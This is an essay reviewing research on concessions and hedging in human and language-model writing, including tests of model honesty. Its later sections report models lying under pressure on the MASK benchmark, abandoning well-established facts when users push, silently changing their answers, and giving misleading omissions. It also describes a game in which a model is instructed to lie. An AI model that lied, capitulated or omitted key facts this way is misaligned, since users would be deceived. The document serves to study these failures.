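Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson (2000), in *Concessive patterns in conversation*, collected about 200 concessions from British and American conversations and radio phone-ins. In the basic three-move pattern, one speaker makes a point, a second accepts it at least in part, and the second then makes a contrasting point. In one conversation, Joanne says that a friend with a history of substance abuse is as healthy as an ox. Lenore objects, "except for his liver". Joanne grants that he has abused his liver but doesn't change her claim, repeating that he is "still healthy as an ox".

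Some speakers concede at length before they disagree. A caller to one phone-in argued that prison was less embarrassing for an offender than an electronic tag, because neighbours might think someone in prison was on holiday. The host agreed and joked that a tagged person would have to stay indoors or hide the device under a large muffler, but then said he would still prefer the tag. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson argue that building up the other side's case this way makes the counter-argument "all the more devastating".

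When speakers disagree first and concede afterwards, listeners often hear them as backing down. Speakers can prevent this by repeating their claim after the concession. By analogy, "The bridge is safe, although the pier has cracks" might sound less sure than "Although the pier has cracks, the bridge is safe." However, the evidence comes from conversation, where the next speaker tends to respond to whatever came last, so it may not apply to a chatbot's written answer.

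In a **show concession**, a speaker makes a claim, grants a point against it and then reasserts it. Antaki and Wetherell named the pattern in 1999. Antaki (2023), in *Show concession*, gives the example of a New Zealander who says that New Zealanders aren't spoilt the way Americans are. The speaker admits that "there are a few" extremes, then concludes that "basically the average New Zealander is unspoilt". Because the exception is trivial, admitting it barely weakens the claim, and it weakens the objection before anyone raises it. Lindström and Londen, in *Concession and reassertion*, describe a very similar pattern in which speakers assert something, back down from it and then return to their original position.

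Newspaper editorials do much the same. Breeze, in *Negotiating alignment in newspaper editorials*, analysed every editorial that the *Guardian* published in 2011. The writers often introduced a point that readers would accept with "of course" or "naturally", then countered it with "but", "yet" or "though". An editorial might say, "Of course bridges are expensive, but this town needs one." Here "of course", which looks like a booster on its own, strengthens the point about cost that the writer is about to outweigh.

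Concessions sometimes involve a change of mind. ICAR separates negotiated concessions, in which a speaker gives ground, from purely linguistic ones, in which the speaker admits that an opposing argument exists but refuses to draw its conclusion. Research on chatbots can use the word in either sense. For example, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models conceded in 8.0% of conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, meaning that the models explicitly reversed their position.

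### Concessions in winning and losing arguments

If concessions strengthen a case, we might expect them to help people win arguments. Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim (2025), in *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts*, list concession among the six relations between clauses that matter most in persuasive writing, but a device can be common in such writing without persuading readers.

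Musi and colleagues tested the effect of concessions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The data contained pairs of comments on a similar topic from the same discussion, one that won a delta and one that didn't. The researchers wanted to count only argumentative concessions, in which a commenter accepts someone else's point and then defends a contrasting view.

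That ruled out sentences such as "Although it is December, there is no snow", which describes a surprising fact and needn't be part of an argument. It also ruled out concessions to imaginary opponents or to common knowledge. Crowd workers in a pilot study kept including these, so the researchers added clues to the instructions. "I agree" and "I understand" suggest a real exchange, while "of course" and "sure" tend to introduce something everybody accepts.

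An expert labelled 980 passages containing "but", "though", "however" or "while" and found 229 argumentative concessions (23%). Groups of five crowd workers labelled another 2,440 passages in two sets but agreed poorly, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.22. After an expert settled the three-to-two votes, 347 of these passages (14%) counted as argumentative concessions. The rest included other kinds of concession and plain contrasts.

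| Argumentative concessions | Winning comments | Losing comments |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's set | 99 | 130 |
| First crowd-labelled set | 78 | 101 |
| Second crowd-labelled set | 85 | 83 |

The losing comments contain more concessions in total, but they also contain more of the four words. Winning comments contain 42% of the occurrences of those words across the whole collection, and 45% of the argumentative concessions. If the labelled passages are a fair sample, chance could easily explain the difference. Musi and colleagues also concluded that these concessions were almost equally common in winning and losing arguments. They found a significant difference only in the first crowd-labelled set, where winning comments had fewer concessions.

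They suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that concessions have little effect on this forum because its rules require civility, so "I see your point, but" sounds routine there. They also ran a program on Yahoo News comments and found concessions in 49.4% of the comments that annotators had called persuasive and 33% of the others. This is weak support, because the annotators judged whether the language seemed persuasive, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The program was also unreliable, as only 38% of the passages it picked out in the second crowd-labelled set were argumentative concessions.

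*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), a later analysis of ChangeMyView, reached a different result. It sorted replies by ten strategies, with language models doing most of the labelling, and found that "conceding and compromising" had the strongest positive association with winning a delta. That category also covers offering a compromise and finding common ground, so a conciliatory reply might help to persuade people even if the narrower "you're right, but" does not.

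These concessions are poor evidence of doubt, whether or not they worked. The forum's rules require direct replies to challenge some part of the original post or ask a clarifying question, so people who wrote "I agree with you, but" were mostly trying to change somebody's mind. The labelling rules excluded most concessions made for show and the "of course" pattern found in editorials, so the study can't show whether those persuade readers.

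### How much doubt should a counterpoint create?

Even a sincere concession can leave a writer almost certain. Suppose a historian is 95% sure that the Mill Lane bridge opened in 1931, then discovers that the parish magazine for that year never mentions it. The magazine might have ignored the opening anyway. Say there is a 40% chance of finding no mention if the bridge opened in 1931, and a 50% chance if it opened in some other year. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

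$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{no mention} \mid \text{opened in 1931})}{P(\text{no mention} \mid \text{opened in another year})} = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8$$

A ratio below 1 counts against the claim. To update, the historian turns 95% into odds of 19 to 1 and multiplies by the ratio:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times 0.8 = 15.2, \qquad \frac{15.2}{1 + 15.2} \approx 0.94$$

The parish magazine's silence lowered the historian's confidence by about one percentage point, to about 94%. "Although the parish magazine doesn't mention it, the bridge opened in 1931" is an honest sentence. Resampling a model 20 times would not detect so small a change, because the standard error at this level of confidence is about five points.

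The same counterpoint matters more to someone who is less sure, lowering their confidence from 50% to 44%. Five independent counterpoints of this strength would together lower 95% to 86%, and a single one with a ratio of 0.1 would lower it to 66%. A writer can use "although" to introduce a counterpoint of either strength.

In 1999, the semanticist Arthur Merin proposed a rule for "but" that fits this arithmetic. According to Linglib's *Decision-Theoretic Semantics*, "A but B" is appropriate when A and B are evidence on opposite sides of some hypothesis and their combined effect favours B's side. Suppose two newspapers report the opening, and such reports are six times as likely if the bridge opened in 1931 as if it didn't. If the reports and the parish magazine's silence are independent evidence, their combined ratio is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, which favours 1931. The historian can therefore write,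 "The parish magazine doesn't mention it, but two newspapers do."

The rule depends on which way the evidence points, not on how sure the writer ends up. With a combined likelihood ratio of 4.8, one historian might go from 24% to 60% confidence and another from 95% to 99%, and both could use the same sentence.

### Four tests for a concession that expresses doubt

Since the connective doesn't show how much a conceded point mattered, the reader has to look for its effect on the rest of the answer. A concession probably expresses doubt if at least one of these is true:

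- The claim becomes narrower.
- The recommendation changes.
- The stated probability drops.
- The conclusion would read differently if the concession were deleted.

Suppose a council plans to reopen the Mill Lane bridge to all traffic on Monday, and a user asks two models whether it should. Here are two invented answers.

Answer A:

> The bridge is safe for all traffic. Admittedly, no inspection can find every fault, and the north pier has a few hairline cracks. But the structure is sound, and the council should go ahead on Monday.

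Answer B:

> The bridge looked safe for all traffic. However, divers have found that the river has washed away some of the ground under the north pier. I'm still confident that it can carry cars, but my estimate of the chance that it can carry lorries has fallen from 90% to 70%. The council should reopen it to cars on Monday and keep lorries off until an engineer has checked the pier.

| Test | Answer A | Answer B |
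|---|---|---|
| Narrower claim | No, it still covers all traffic | Yes, from all traffic to cars |
| Changed recommendation | No, the plan goes ahead | Yes, lorries have to wait |
| Lower probability | None given | Yes, from 90% to 70% for lorries |
| Different without the concession | No, the claim and advice still stand | Yes, the ban on lorries would have no explanation |

Answer A is a show concession, because it makes a claim, admits minor faults and then repeats the claim. Its remark about inspections applies to every bridge, so it gives no information about this one. In Answer B, the fall from 90% to 70% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.26, so the divers' report counts for much more than the missing entry in the parish magazine.

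### Where the tests can fail

The tests can miss small doubts. The historian whose confidence drops from 95% to 94% has no reason to change the claim or the advice, and few people would bother to report the new figure. The cracks could likewise have slightly lowered the confidence of a model that gave Answer A. Failing all four tests is therefore evidence against serious doubt, but not against slight doubt.

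Readers can also mistake a concession for doubt when the speaker has narrowed a claim and is quite certain of what remains. In another conversation that Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson discuss, Charles complains that New York's independent coffeehouses have no character. Steve agrees about those outside Greenwich Village but says that some inside it are nice. He has divided the claim in two and seems sure of both parts. Antaki also describes "concessive repair", in which speakers concede a point to tone down something they have just exaggerated. They may never have believed the stronger version.

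A recommendation depends on what is at stake as well as on confidence. If the council will allow lorries on the bridge only when it is at least 99% sure the bridge can carry them, a drop in confidence from 99.5% to 98.5% changes the advice. If the question is only whether to print 1931 on a leaflet, a larger drop, from 95% to 80%, may not change the advice.

A stated probability is also just text the model has written. The model may have made up Answer B's "90%" to show how far it had moved. A researcher could check by asking the model the question many times, with and without the divers' report, and comparing how often it judges the bridge fit for lorries. If the report makes no difference, the stated fall from 90% to 70% doesn't reflect a real change in the model's judgement.

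The deletion test relies on the reader's judgement. Without its middle sentence, Answer A might sound more reassuring to some people and less balanced to others. It is better to compare what the two versions claim and advise than how they sound.

A researcher with thousands of answers might want a language model to apply the tests, but models have had trouble with concessions. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested whether they could use connectives to infer facts about invented things. For example, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" suggests that wugs are the leafy ones, since otherwise the preference wouldn't be surprising. Every model performed at chance on concessive connectives, and often below chance when "although" came first. Newer models may do better, but researchers should compare a model's labels with people's on a sample of the answers before using one for this.

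## What do language models do when they concede or hesitate?

Language models often concede a point or sound hesitant without changing their answer. Under pressure they sometimes change it, and they can do so without conceding anything. Researchers have studied this behaviour in essays, which show how a model words its doubts, and in conversations, which are needed to see whether it keeps its answer when challenged.

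### Grounded markers and performed hesitancy

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count performed hesitancy. It compares 225 argumentative texts in three groups of 75. Experts wrote the first group for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote the second for Medium and *Real Life* magazine. Four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) generated the third. All the human texts predate ChatGPT's release.

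Bakhshi separates grounded markers, which the paper calls "genuine", from performed ones. Grounded markers include modal verbs such as "may", adverbs such as "probably", phrases that limit the basis of a claim ("judging by the biopsy results") and verbs that indicate evidence ("we measured").

Performed markers come in two types. Complexity tokens are stock phrases for calling a subject difficult without giving a reason, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". Meta-epistemic gestures, such as "from a certain perspective", make a claim sound conditional without stating the condition.

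The grounded category is broad enough to include "perhaps" with no evidence attached, as well as the boosters "clearly" and "certainly". So the split is between conventional epistemic markers and vague talk of difficulty or perspective.

### The two formulas

Bakhshi's formulas use rates per sentence. For each text, $\varepsilon_g$ is the number of grounded markers divided by the number of sentences, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the same for performed markers. A third rate, $\rho$, counts rhetorical devices such as lists of three and rhetorical questions. The genuine-to-performed ratio $\gamma$ and the form-meaning divergence $\delta$ are then

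$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon_g}{\varepsilon_p + 1}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\rho \cdot \varepsilon_p}{\varepsilon_g + 1}$$

The divergence is meant to be high when a text combines elaborate rhetoric with performed hesitancy and has little grounding. Here is an invented document with five sentences:

> The future of the Mill Lane bridge is a **deeply nuanced** question. **Judging by the divers' report**, the north pier **may** have moved. Repairs will **probably** cost two million pounds. **From a certain perspective**, the bridge is worth saving. It is **old, handsome and loved**.

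It has three grounded markers ("judging by", "may" and "probably"), two performed ones ("deeply nuanced" and "from a certain perspective") and one rhetorical device, the list of three. The rates are therefore 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives

$$\gamma = \frac{0.6}{1.4} \approx 0.43, \qquad \delta = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{1.6} = 0.05$$

According to the paper, a $\gamma$ above 1 means that grounded markers outweigh performed ones, and a $\gamma$ below 1 means the reverse. This document is a counterexample, because it scores 0.43 although its grounded markers outnumber its performed ones by three to two. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it is much larger than any realistic rate of performed markers. A text could pass the cut-off only with more than one grounded marker per sentence.

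### What the texts contained

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Open-ended conclusions | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

Models used performed markers at twice the rate of either human group, with about 12 in a typical model essay and 5 in an expert one. Judging by the averages, most of the excess seems to come from gestures such as "it depends on how one defines causation". Complexity tokens were only moderately more common in the models' essays, with 7.3 per essay to the experts' 4.6.

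The two composite scores add little to these counts. Dividing the average rate of grounded markers by the average rate of performed ones gives about 5.0 for experts, 3.1 for non-experts and 2.1 for models. The genuine-to-performed ratio, which adds 1 in its calculation, instead makes models appear better grounded than non-experts. The models' divergence score is nearly double the experts', about what the doubled rate of performed markers would produce by itself.

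An open-ended conclusion leaves the question unresolved because the evidence can't settle it. Eighteen of the 75 model essays ended this way, compared with two of the expert essays. Bakhshi suggests that models have learned phrases such as "remains an open question" as a surface pattern. That is possible, but a conclusion with this label can still have a good reason for its uncertainty. One of the paper's examples leaves open what dark matter is made of because current detectors aren't sensitive enough to settle it, which is a specific and checkable reason.

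### Why the doubled rate is hard to interpret

The biggest problem is that Bakhshi told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human writers had no such instructions. They had also presumably chosen subjects they had something to say about, while the models had to answer a question taken from an expert's text.

Bakhshi thinks that the instruction to be honest reduced performed hesitancy, and that ordinary model output would therefore contain even more of it. The instruction could just as easily have increased it. A model that has to discuss uncertainty about free will may write that the question "admits no easy answers" for lack of anything more specific. A second set of essays, written without the instruction, would help show which effect it had.

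The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them and Bakhshi did not formally check them against human coders. The gap between models and experts is 0.057 markers per sentence. If the annotating model wrongly flagged one extra sentence in twenty in the models' prose, that error would account for most of the gap.

Bakhshi judged hesitancy to be "performed" from its wording alone, without measuring what the model believed. A model could be quite unsure of a claim and express this only in vague terms. Labelling sentences one at a time can also miss reasons given later. For example, "The date is hard to settle" gives no reason for the doubt, but the next sentence might explain that the archive burned down and two newspapers disagree.

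Resampling a model's answers could test whether markers labelled "performed" deserve the label. A researcher would compare the model's intrinsic confidence in claims that carry these markers with its confidence in claims that have grounded markers or none. If the confidence did not differ, there would be good reason to call the markers performed. The test would be harder to apply to claims about free will than to dates, but resampled answers about free will can still contradict each other.

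Bakhshi also found no significant differences between the four models and concluded that language models in general show this pattern. With only 12 to 31 essays from each model, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The safest conclusion is that these models, given these instructions, used more vague expressions of difficulty than the human writers.

### Concessions in public debates

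Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, used a more neutral prompt. They asked five newer models for essays of about 350 words on questions from *New York Times* debates, without telling them to concede anything or discuss uncertainty. They compared these essays with 1,039 that people had written for the newspaper, and ran a similar comparison with 448 longer contributions to *Boston Review* forums.

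Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, labelled the role of every paragraph. A **concession** grants that an opposing concern has real force. A **counterclaim** sets out an opposing view without taking a side, and a **rebuttal** argues against one. The other roles include stating the thesis, supporting it and proposing a course of action. A paragraph could have up to two labels, so "While the proposal has real merit, it ignores the cost" would count as both a concession and a rebuttal.

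With these labels, the researchers could examine what writers do immediately after they concede:

| Paragraph after a concession | *New York Times*, people | *New York Times*, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the essay's case | 47.1% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Proposes a course of action | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |

These percentages measure what follows a concession, not how often anyone concedes. In the newspaper debates, models were about twice as likely as people to follow a concession with a proposal. But they were also about twice as likely to do so after a rebuttal, and more than twice as likely after a supporting paragraph. The pattern therefore reflects the models' general tendency to make proposals more than how they handle objections. In the longer essays, the difference after concessions nearly disappears.

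The role labels are also fairly unreliable. Two of the researchers chose the same labels for only 54% of 83 test paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.49. Gemini matched their agreed labels for 51%, so small differences in the table, such as 47.1% against 40.6%, deserve little weight.

Models also put concessions into their main arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models granted that basic hygiene prevents disease, then advised against an anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five models balanced the same gain against the same risk. The summaries of their arguments all begin with "While", but that isn't good evidence of the models' own style, because Gemini wrote the summaries and also used "While" for some of the human arguments.

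The models took weaker positions than people did on questions with two clear sides. Kim and colleagues classed a position as strong if the writer firmly endorsed one side, and as weak if the writer leaned to one side but qualified or hedged the conclusion. Human essays took a strong position 76.1% of the time and a weak one about 17% of the time, compared with 63.4% and about 27% for model essays. The newspaper had invited its contributors, perhaps partly for their firm opinions, so the comparison may exaggerate how mild the models are.

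A weak position needn't be uncertain, since a model could be entirely sure that the best policy is a compromise. Kim and colleagues also use "hedged" for supporting points that balance several interests without committing to a specific action. One of their examples, a sentence saying that a global framework "must guarantee" surrogate mothers medical care and insurance, contains no hedge in the linguistic sense.

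### Three outcomes in a conversation

In a conversation, researchers can compare what a model says before and after an objection. Suppose a model has said that the Mill Lane bridge opened in 1931, and the user points out that the engineer's certificate gives 1934. These are three invented replies:

| Outcome | Reply |
|---|---|
| The words concede and the answer holds | "You're right that the certificate says 1934, but it records the final repairs. The bridge opened in 1931." |
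| The words concede and the answer changes | "You're right, I was mistaken. The bridge opened in 1934." |
| The answer changes without a concession | "The bridge opened in 1934, according to the engineer's certificate." |

A program that counted "you're right" would give the first two replies the same score and find nothing in the third, although the model changed its answer there. Whether the model should change its answer depends on the evidence.

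### Granting doubts about knowledge

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of well-established claims, such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

The messages put four kinds of pressure on the model, and none offered evidence about the claim itself. Some questioned whether a model can know anything, since it learned everything from data it can't check. Others appealed to friendship and trust, criticised the model's way of arguing, or used its earlier admissions against it.

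The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly stopped taking a side. If it disclaimed certainty but still affirmed the true claim, as in "I can't verify this independently, but the Earth is round", they counted it as holding firm, even though a stance analysis might score that sentence as a sign of doubt.

One of their messages was written for models that answered this way. It accused the model of "conceding the epistemology while quietly preserving every practical implication of knowledge", and told it to stop adding padding. The accusation treats a reasonable reply as an evasion. A model would learn from text on a round Earth or a flat one, so admitting that it did has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither shape. If the admission justified suspending judgement about the Earth, it would also justify suspending judgement about whatever the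 user claimed instead.

Nevertheless, every model eventually gave up the claims the researchers tested. The October models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some February models rejected those appeals but gave way to arguments about knowledge. They first granted a general point, such as that their confidence was "merely distributional weight", meaning a product of patterns in their training data. They then applied that point to the particular claim and finally gave it up.

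A model could therefore make the same admission whether it then kept its position or changed it. Some models also changed their position without saying so directly. In one conversation, the model called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim that the Moon landings were faked, but didn't make that claim itself.

These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers ran five conversations for each model and claim, and recorded a failure if it happened in any of the five. They didn't report how many conversations ended with the model endorsing the falsehood and how many with it withholding judgement. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped when the model gave way or continued for 20 turns, so it's hard to tell how long the changes lasted.

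The replies also don't establish what the models believed. Some of the messages told the model to use "no caveats" and state the falsehood plainly, so a model that wrote "The Earth is flat" may only have been following instructions. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical replies, but acknowledge that a model could be playing along without saying so. They did not test people, and some people might say the same things to end a tiresome conversation.

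They observe that, when giving way, no model kept its belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. That is true by definition, because giving way means dropping the belief. A more useful figure would be how often models admitted they couldn't answer the argument but still kept the belief.

### Conceding an assigned position

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports rates of concession from several experiments. People answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a model instructed to argue for one of the options, whether or not it was correct. In the last experiment, some advisers were people with the same instructions.

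The researchers had a language model label 3,563 conversations, with separate labels for two things that people might call conceding: acknowledging the other person's view, as in "I get why you'd think that, but...", and explicitly abandoning the assigned position. Acknowledgement occurred in 52% of conversations, while explicit abandonment occurred in only 4.0% of the models' conversations and 6.4% of the human advisers'. At least nine in ten conversations with an acknowledgement therefore contained no explicit abandonment.

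Models acknowledged the other person's view more often when arguing for a falsehood. They were also less likely to persuade people when they acknowledged their view, but that link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for other features of the conversation, including whether the person disagreed. The models may simply have acknowledged objections more often when they faced more of them.

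The rate of explicit reversal varied enormously with the set-up:

| Conversations | Explicit reversals |
|---|---|
| Models arguing for the right answer | 1 in 1,467 |
| Models arguing for a wrong answer | 8.0% |
| Wrong answer, person already agreed | 2.6% |
| Wrong answer, person disagreed | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer, a person's first conversation | 1.9% |
| Wrong answer, a person's fifth conversation | 13.3% |
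| Wrong answer to the sourdough question | 54% |
| GPT-5, all conversations | 0 in 702 |

In the sourdough question, a starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to work out when it is half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but some models had to argue for day 5. Anyone can check this in one step, so a persuader has little room to argue. This question alone produced nearly half of all the models' reversals, while 11 of the 30 questions produced none.

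The rise from the first conversation to the fifth may partly reflect models tending to follow instructions less well as a session gets longer, as the researchers suggest. But the design probably contributed too, because the model always disagreed with the person in the fifth conversation and only half the time in the earlier ones, and disagreement was associated with many more reversals.

GPT-5 never reversed itself, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions. But on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had still reversed itself in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. The researchers think GPT-5 was better at following instructions. Its lack of reversals doesn't show that it was surer of the answers, since it made false statements in 96% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong one.

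Because the researchers assigned the positions, a reversal here means something different from one in the tests by Sokol and colleagues. A model that writes "Actually, the answer is day 9" has stopped defending an assigned falsehood, and may never have been uncertain about the answer. About a fifth of the models' reversals came in their first message, before the person had replied to any argument. In 14 of the 119 reversals, the model corrected someone who had already agreed with the wrong answer.

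### Changing the answer without conceding

The same experiments show that a label for concessions can easily miss a change of position. While checking the labels, the researchers noticed that some advisers never argued for their assigned answer. They searched for these cases separately and found them in 3.5% of the models' conversations and 9.1% of the human advisers'. The label for explicit reversal had covered only 30% of the models' cases and 39% of the human ones. For every five conversations in which a model openly reversed itself, there were about three in which it failed to argue its side without saying so.

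These cases are an imperfect example of an answer that changes silently, because the adviser departed from its instructions rather than from an answer it had already given. The multiple-choice set-up of *Who Flips?* is a cleaner test. Comparing the options a model chose before and after a challenge reveals every change, whether or not the reply mentions it.

Ordinary users can make the same comparison only if they still have the first answer. Someone who starts reading the conversation about the bridge at "The bridge opened in 1934, according to the engineer's certificate" will see a plain statement with a source and no sign that the model had just given a different date.

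## Can stance words show whether a model is being candid?

Stance words alone can't show whether a model is being candid, because candour also depends on what the model leaves out. A reader can count the hedges and boosters in an answer, but can't tell which facts are missing without knowing what information the model had. To test candour, a researcher therefore needs both the answer and a list of what the model could have told the reader.

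### Four answers about one bridge

Suppose a driver asks a model whether the Mill Lane bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry, and the model has read the engineer's file. For the first answer below, the file records a successful 30-tonne test last month and no faults. For the other three, the file dates that test to 2009 and reports that an inspector found a crack in the north pier this March. All four answers are invented.

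| Case | Answer |
|---|---|
| Confident and candid | "The bridge can **certainly** carry the lorry. It passed a 30-tonne test last month, and the file records no faults." |
| Hedged and candid | "The bridge can **probably** carry the lorry, as it passed a 30-tonne test in 2009. But the north pier **may** be weaker now, because an inspector found a crack in March." |
| Hedged to avoid commitment | "The bridge can **probably** carry the lorry, as bridges of this type are built for traffic. But conditions **may** differ between places, so it is wise to consider every relevant factor." |
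| Confident and misleading | "The bridge can **certainly** carry the lorry. It passed a 30-tonne test." |

A program that counts markers would score the two hedged answers the same. Each has 31 words, two hedges, no boosters and one "but", so each has a net stance of about −6.5. Only the candid answer mentions the crack. The other is performed hesitancy, with a warning that would apply to any bridge.

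Boosters are no more helpful. Both confident answers contain "certainly", and the misleading one is accurate in what it says about the test but omits its age and the crack.

People write evasive answers too, sometimes to protect themselves in case they are wrong. They also hedge more when the consequences are serious or when they are talking to someone of higher status, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). A model could pick up the same habit from human text without having any reputation to protect.

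### Stance words in human lies

Psychologists have long looked for verbal signs of lying, and stance words have turned out to be weak ones. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues in behaviour and speech, and found that many had little or no link with lying. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) focused on cues that computer programs can count. Hauch and colleagues expected liars to use more tentative words and fewer words expressing certainty, because liars might feel guilty or have less invested in their claims.

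They expressed each difference in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size:

$$g = \frac{\text{average in true accounts} - \text{average in lies}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A positive value means that the words were more common in true accounts.

| Words counted | Studies | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps", "seem") | 19 | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
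| Modal verbs ("can", "should") | 25 | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Certainty words ("always", "clear", "never") | 18 | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.01 |
| Exclusive words ("but", "except", "without") | 18 | 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.31 |

Truth-tellers used more tentative words than liars, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the difference was tiny. If the counts follow bell curves, a random true account contains more tentative words than a random lie about 54% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Certainty words and modal verbs showed no reliable difference.

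The largest effect in the table is for words such as "but", which truth-tellers used more than liars did. Hauch and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of lying, which leads people to tell simpler stories. A lexicon that counts "but" as a sign of doubt would therefore tend to give truthful people higher doubt scores.

The setting can change these results considerably. Hauch and colleagues cite one study as an exception for tentative words. It examined 78 people who pleaded on television for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted about half of them of killing that person, and the killers had used more tentative words than the sincere relatives. The effect for words such as "but" rose to 0.47 when people described neutral events. Liars tended to say less than truth-tellers, but the difference was 0.69 in two-way, in-person conversations and only 0.10 in typed accounts.

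Liars can also sound unsure without using unsure words. In the earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues, liars seemed more uncertain to listeners than truth-tellers did, by 0.30 standard deviations. Tone of voice, which a written chatbot answer lacks, may explain part of that difference. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* describes many word-based cues as weak or heavily dependent on context.

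Applying even the reliable effects to language models would be risky. The usual explanations for these effects involve guilt, fear of being caught and the strain of keeping a story straight, and there is little reason to assume that a model produces falsehoods under the same conditions.

### Separating belief from statement

A false answer is only a lie if the speaker believes something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of models around this distinction. It has 1,500 examples, each concerning a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

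1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement that would look better with a different figure.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes/no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief.
3. A language model works out what position each answer takes, and a program compares the pressured statement with the belief.

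The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and they call the belief inaccurate if it doesn't match the facts. So a model that consistently dates the Mill Lane bridge to 1931, including under pressure, is honest even if the bridge opened in 1934.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose figures they list, the share of examples containing a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

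MASK puts non-committal answers in a separate category. The judge treats "some people say" as taking no position, and the researchers record the answer as evasive. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that lied on 30 of 100 questions would score 70% whether it answered the other 70 truthfully or evaded them. Ren and colleagues report evasion alongside the score, which lets readers tell these cases apart.

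MASK also excludes lies of omission by design. A true statement about the bridge's 30-tonne test would pass, even if the model did not mention the crack. MASK is therefore a good test of whether models contradict themselves under pressure, but not a complete test of candour.

Some responses that MASK counts as lies may not be lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model given a persona might be lying, might have changed its belief or might be playing a part. According to a summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one type of MASK prompt asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another asks for disinformation. The person who made the request may not be deceived, though the eventual audience could be.

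Ren and colleagues partly answered this by following up statements GPT-4o had made under pressure with a question designed to remove the pressure, which asked whether the statements were true. The model's replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. So the model could usually identify its own false statements, whether or not it had been playing a part.

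Two studies address how to establish what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as the answer that a model's ordinary assistant persona gives consistently across five samples. It drops any question the assistant gets wrong, so that every remaining lie contradicts something the model can get right. *Did you lie?* (2026) separates evidence of belief into three kinds, based on the model's behaviour, its internal workings, or the researchers having instilled the belief themselves. It warns that none of these may be enough, since different beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

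### Counting hedges when a model may deceive

Counts of hedges or boosters are hard to find in tests that establish the model's belief first. Researchers could count them in MASK's answers, but they would have to include the evasive answers as a third group. MASK's judge classes the most non-committal answers as evasive, so comparing only the honest and dishonest answers would understate how much models hedge under pressure.

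The nearest available evidence comes from a game described in *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026). Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an invented crime, such as sending an offensive email. The instructions made one copy guilty and allowed it to lie, while the other had to tell the truth. Visitors could ask each copy up to four questions before deciding which to switch off. The researchers searched 2,269 replies for 19 Italian hedges, including "forse" ("perhaps") and "credo" ("I believe").

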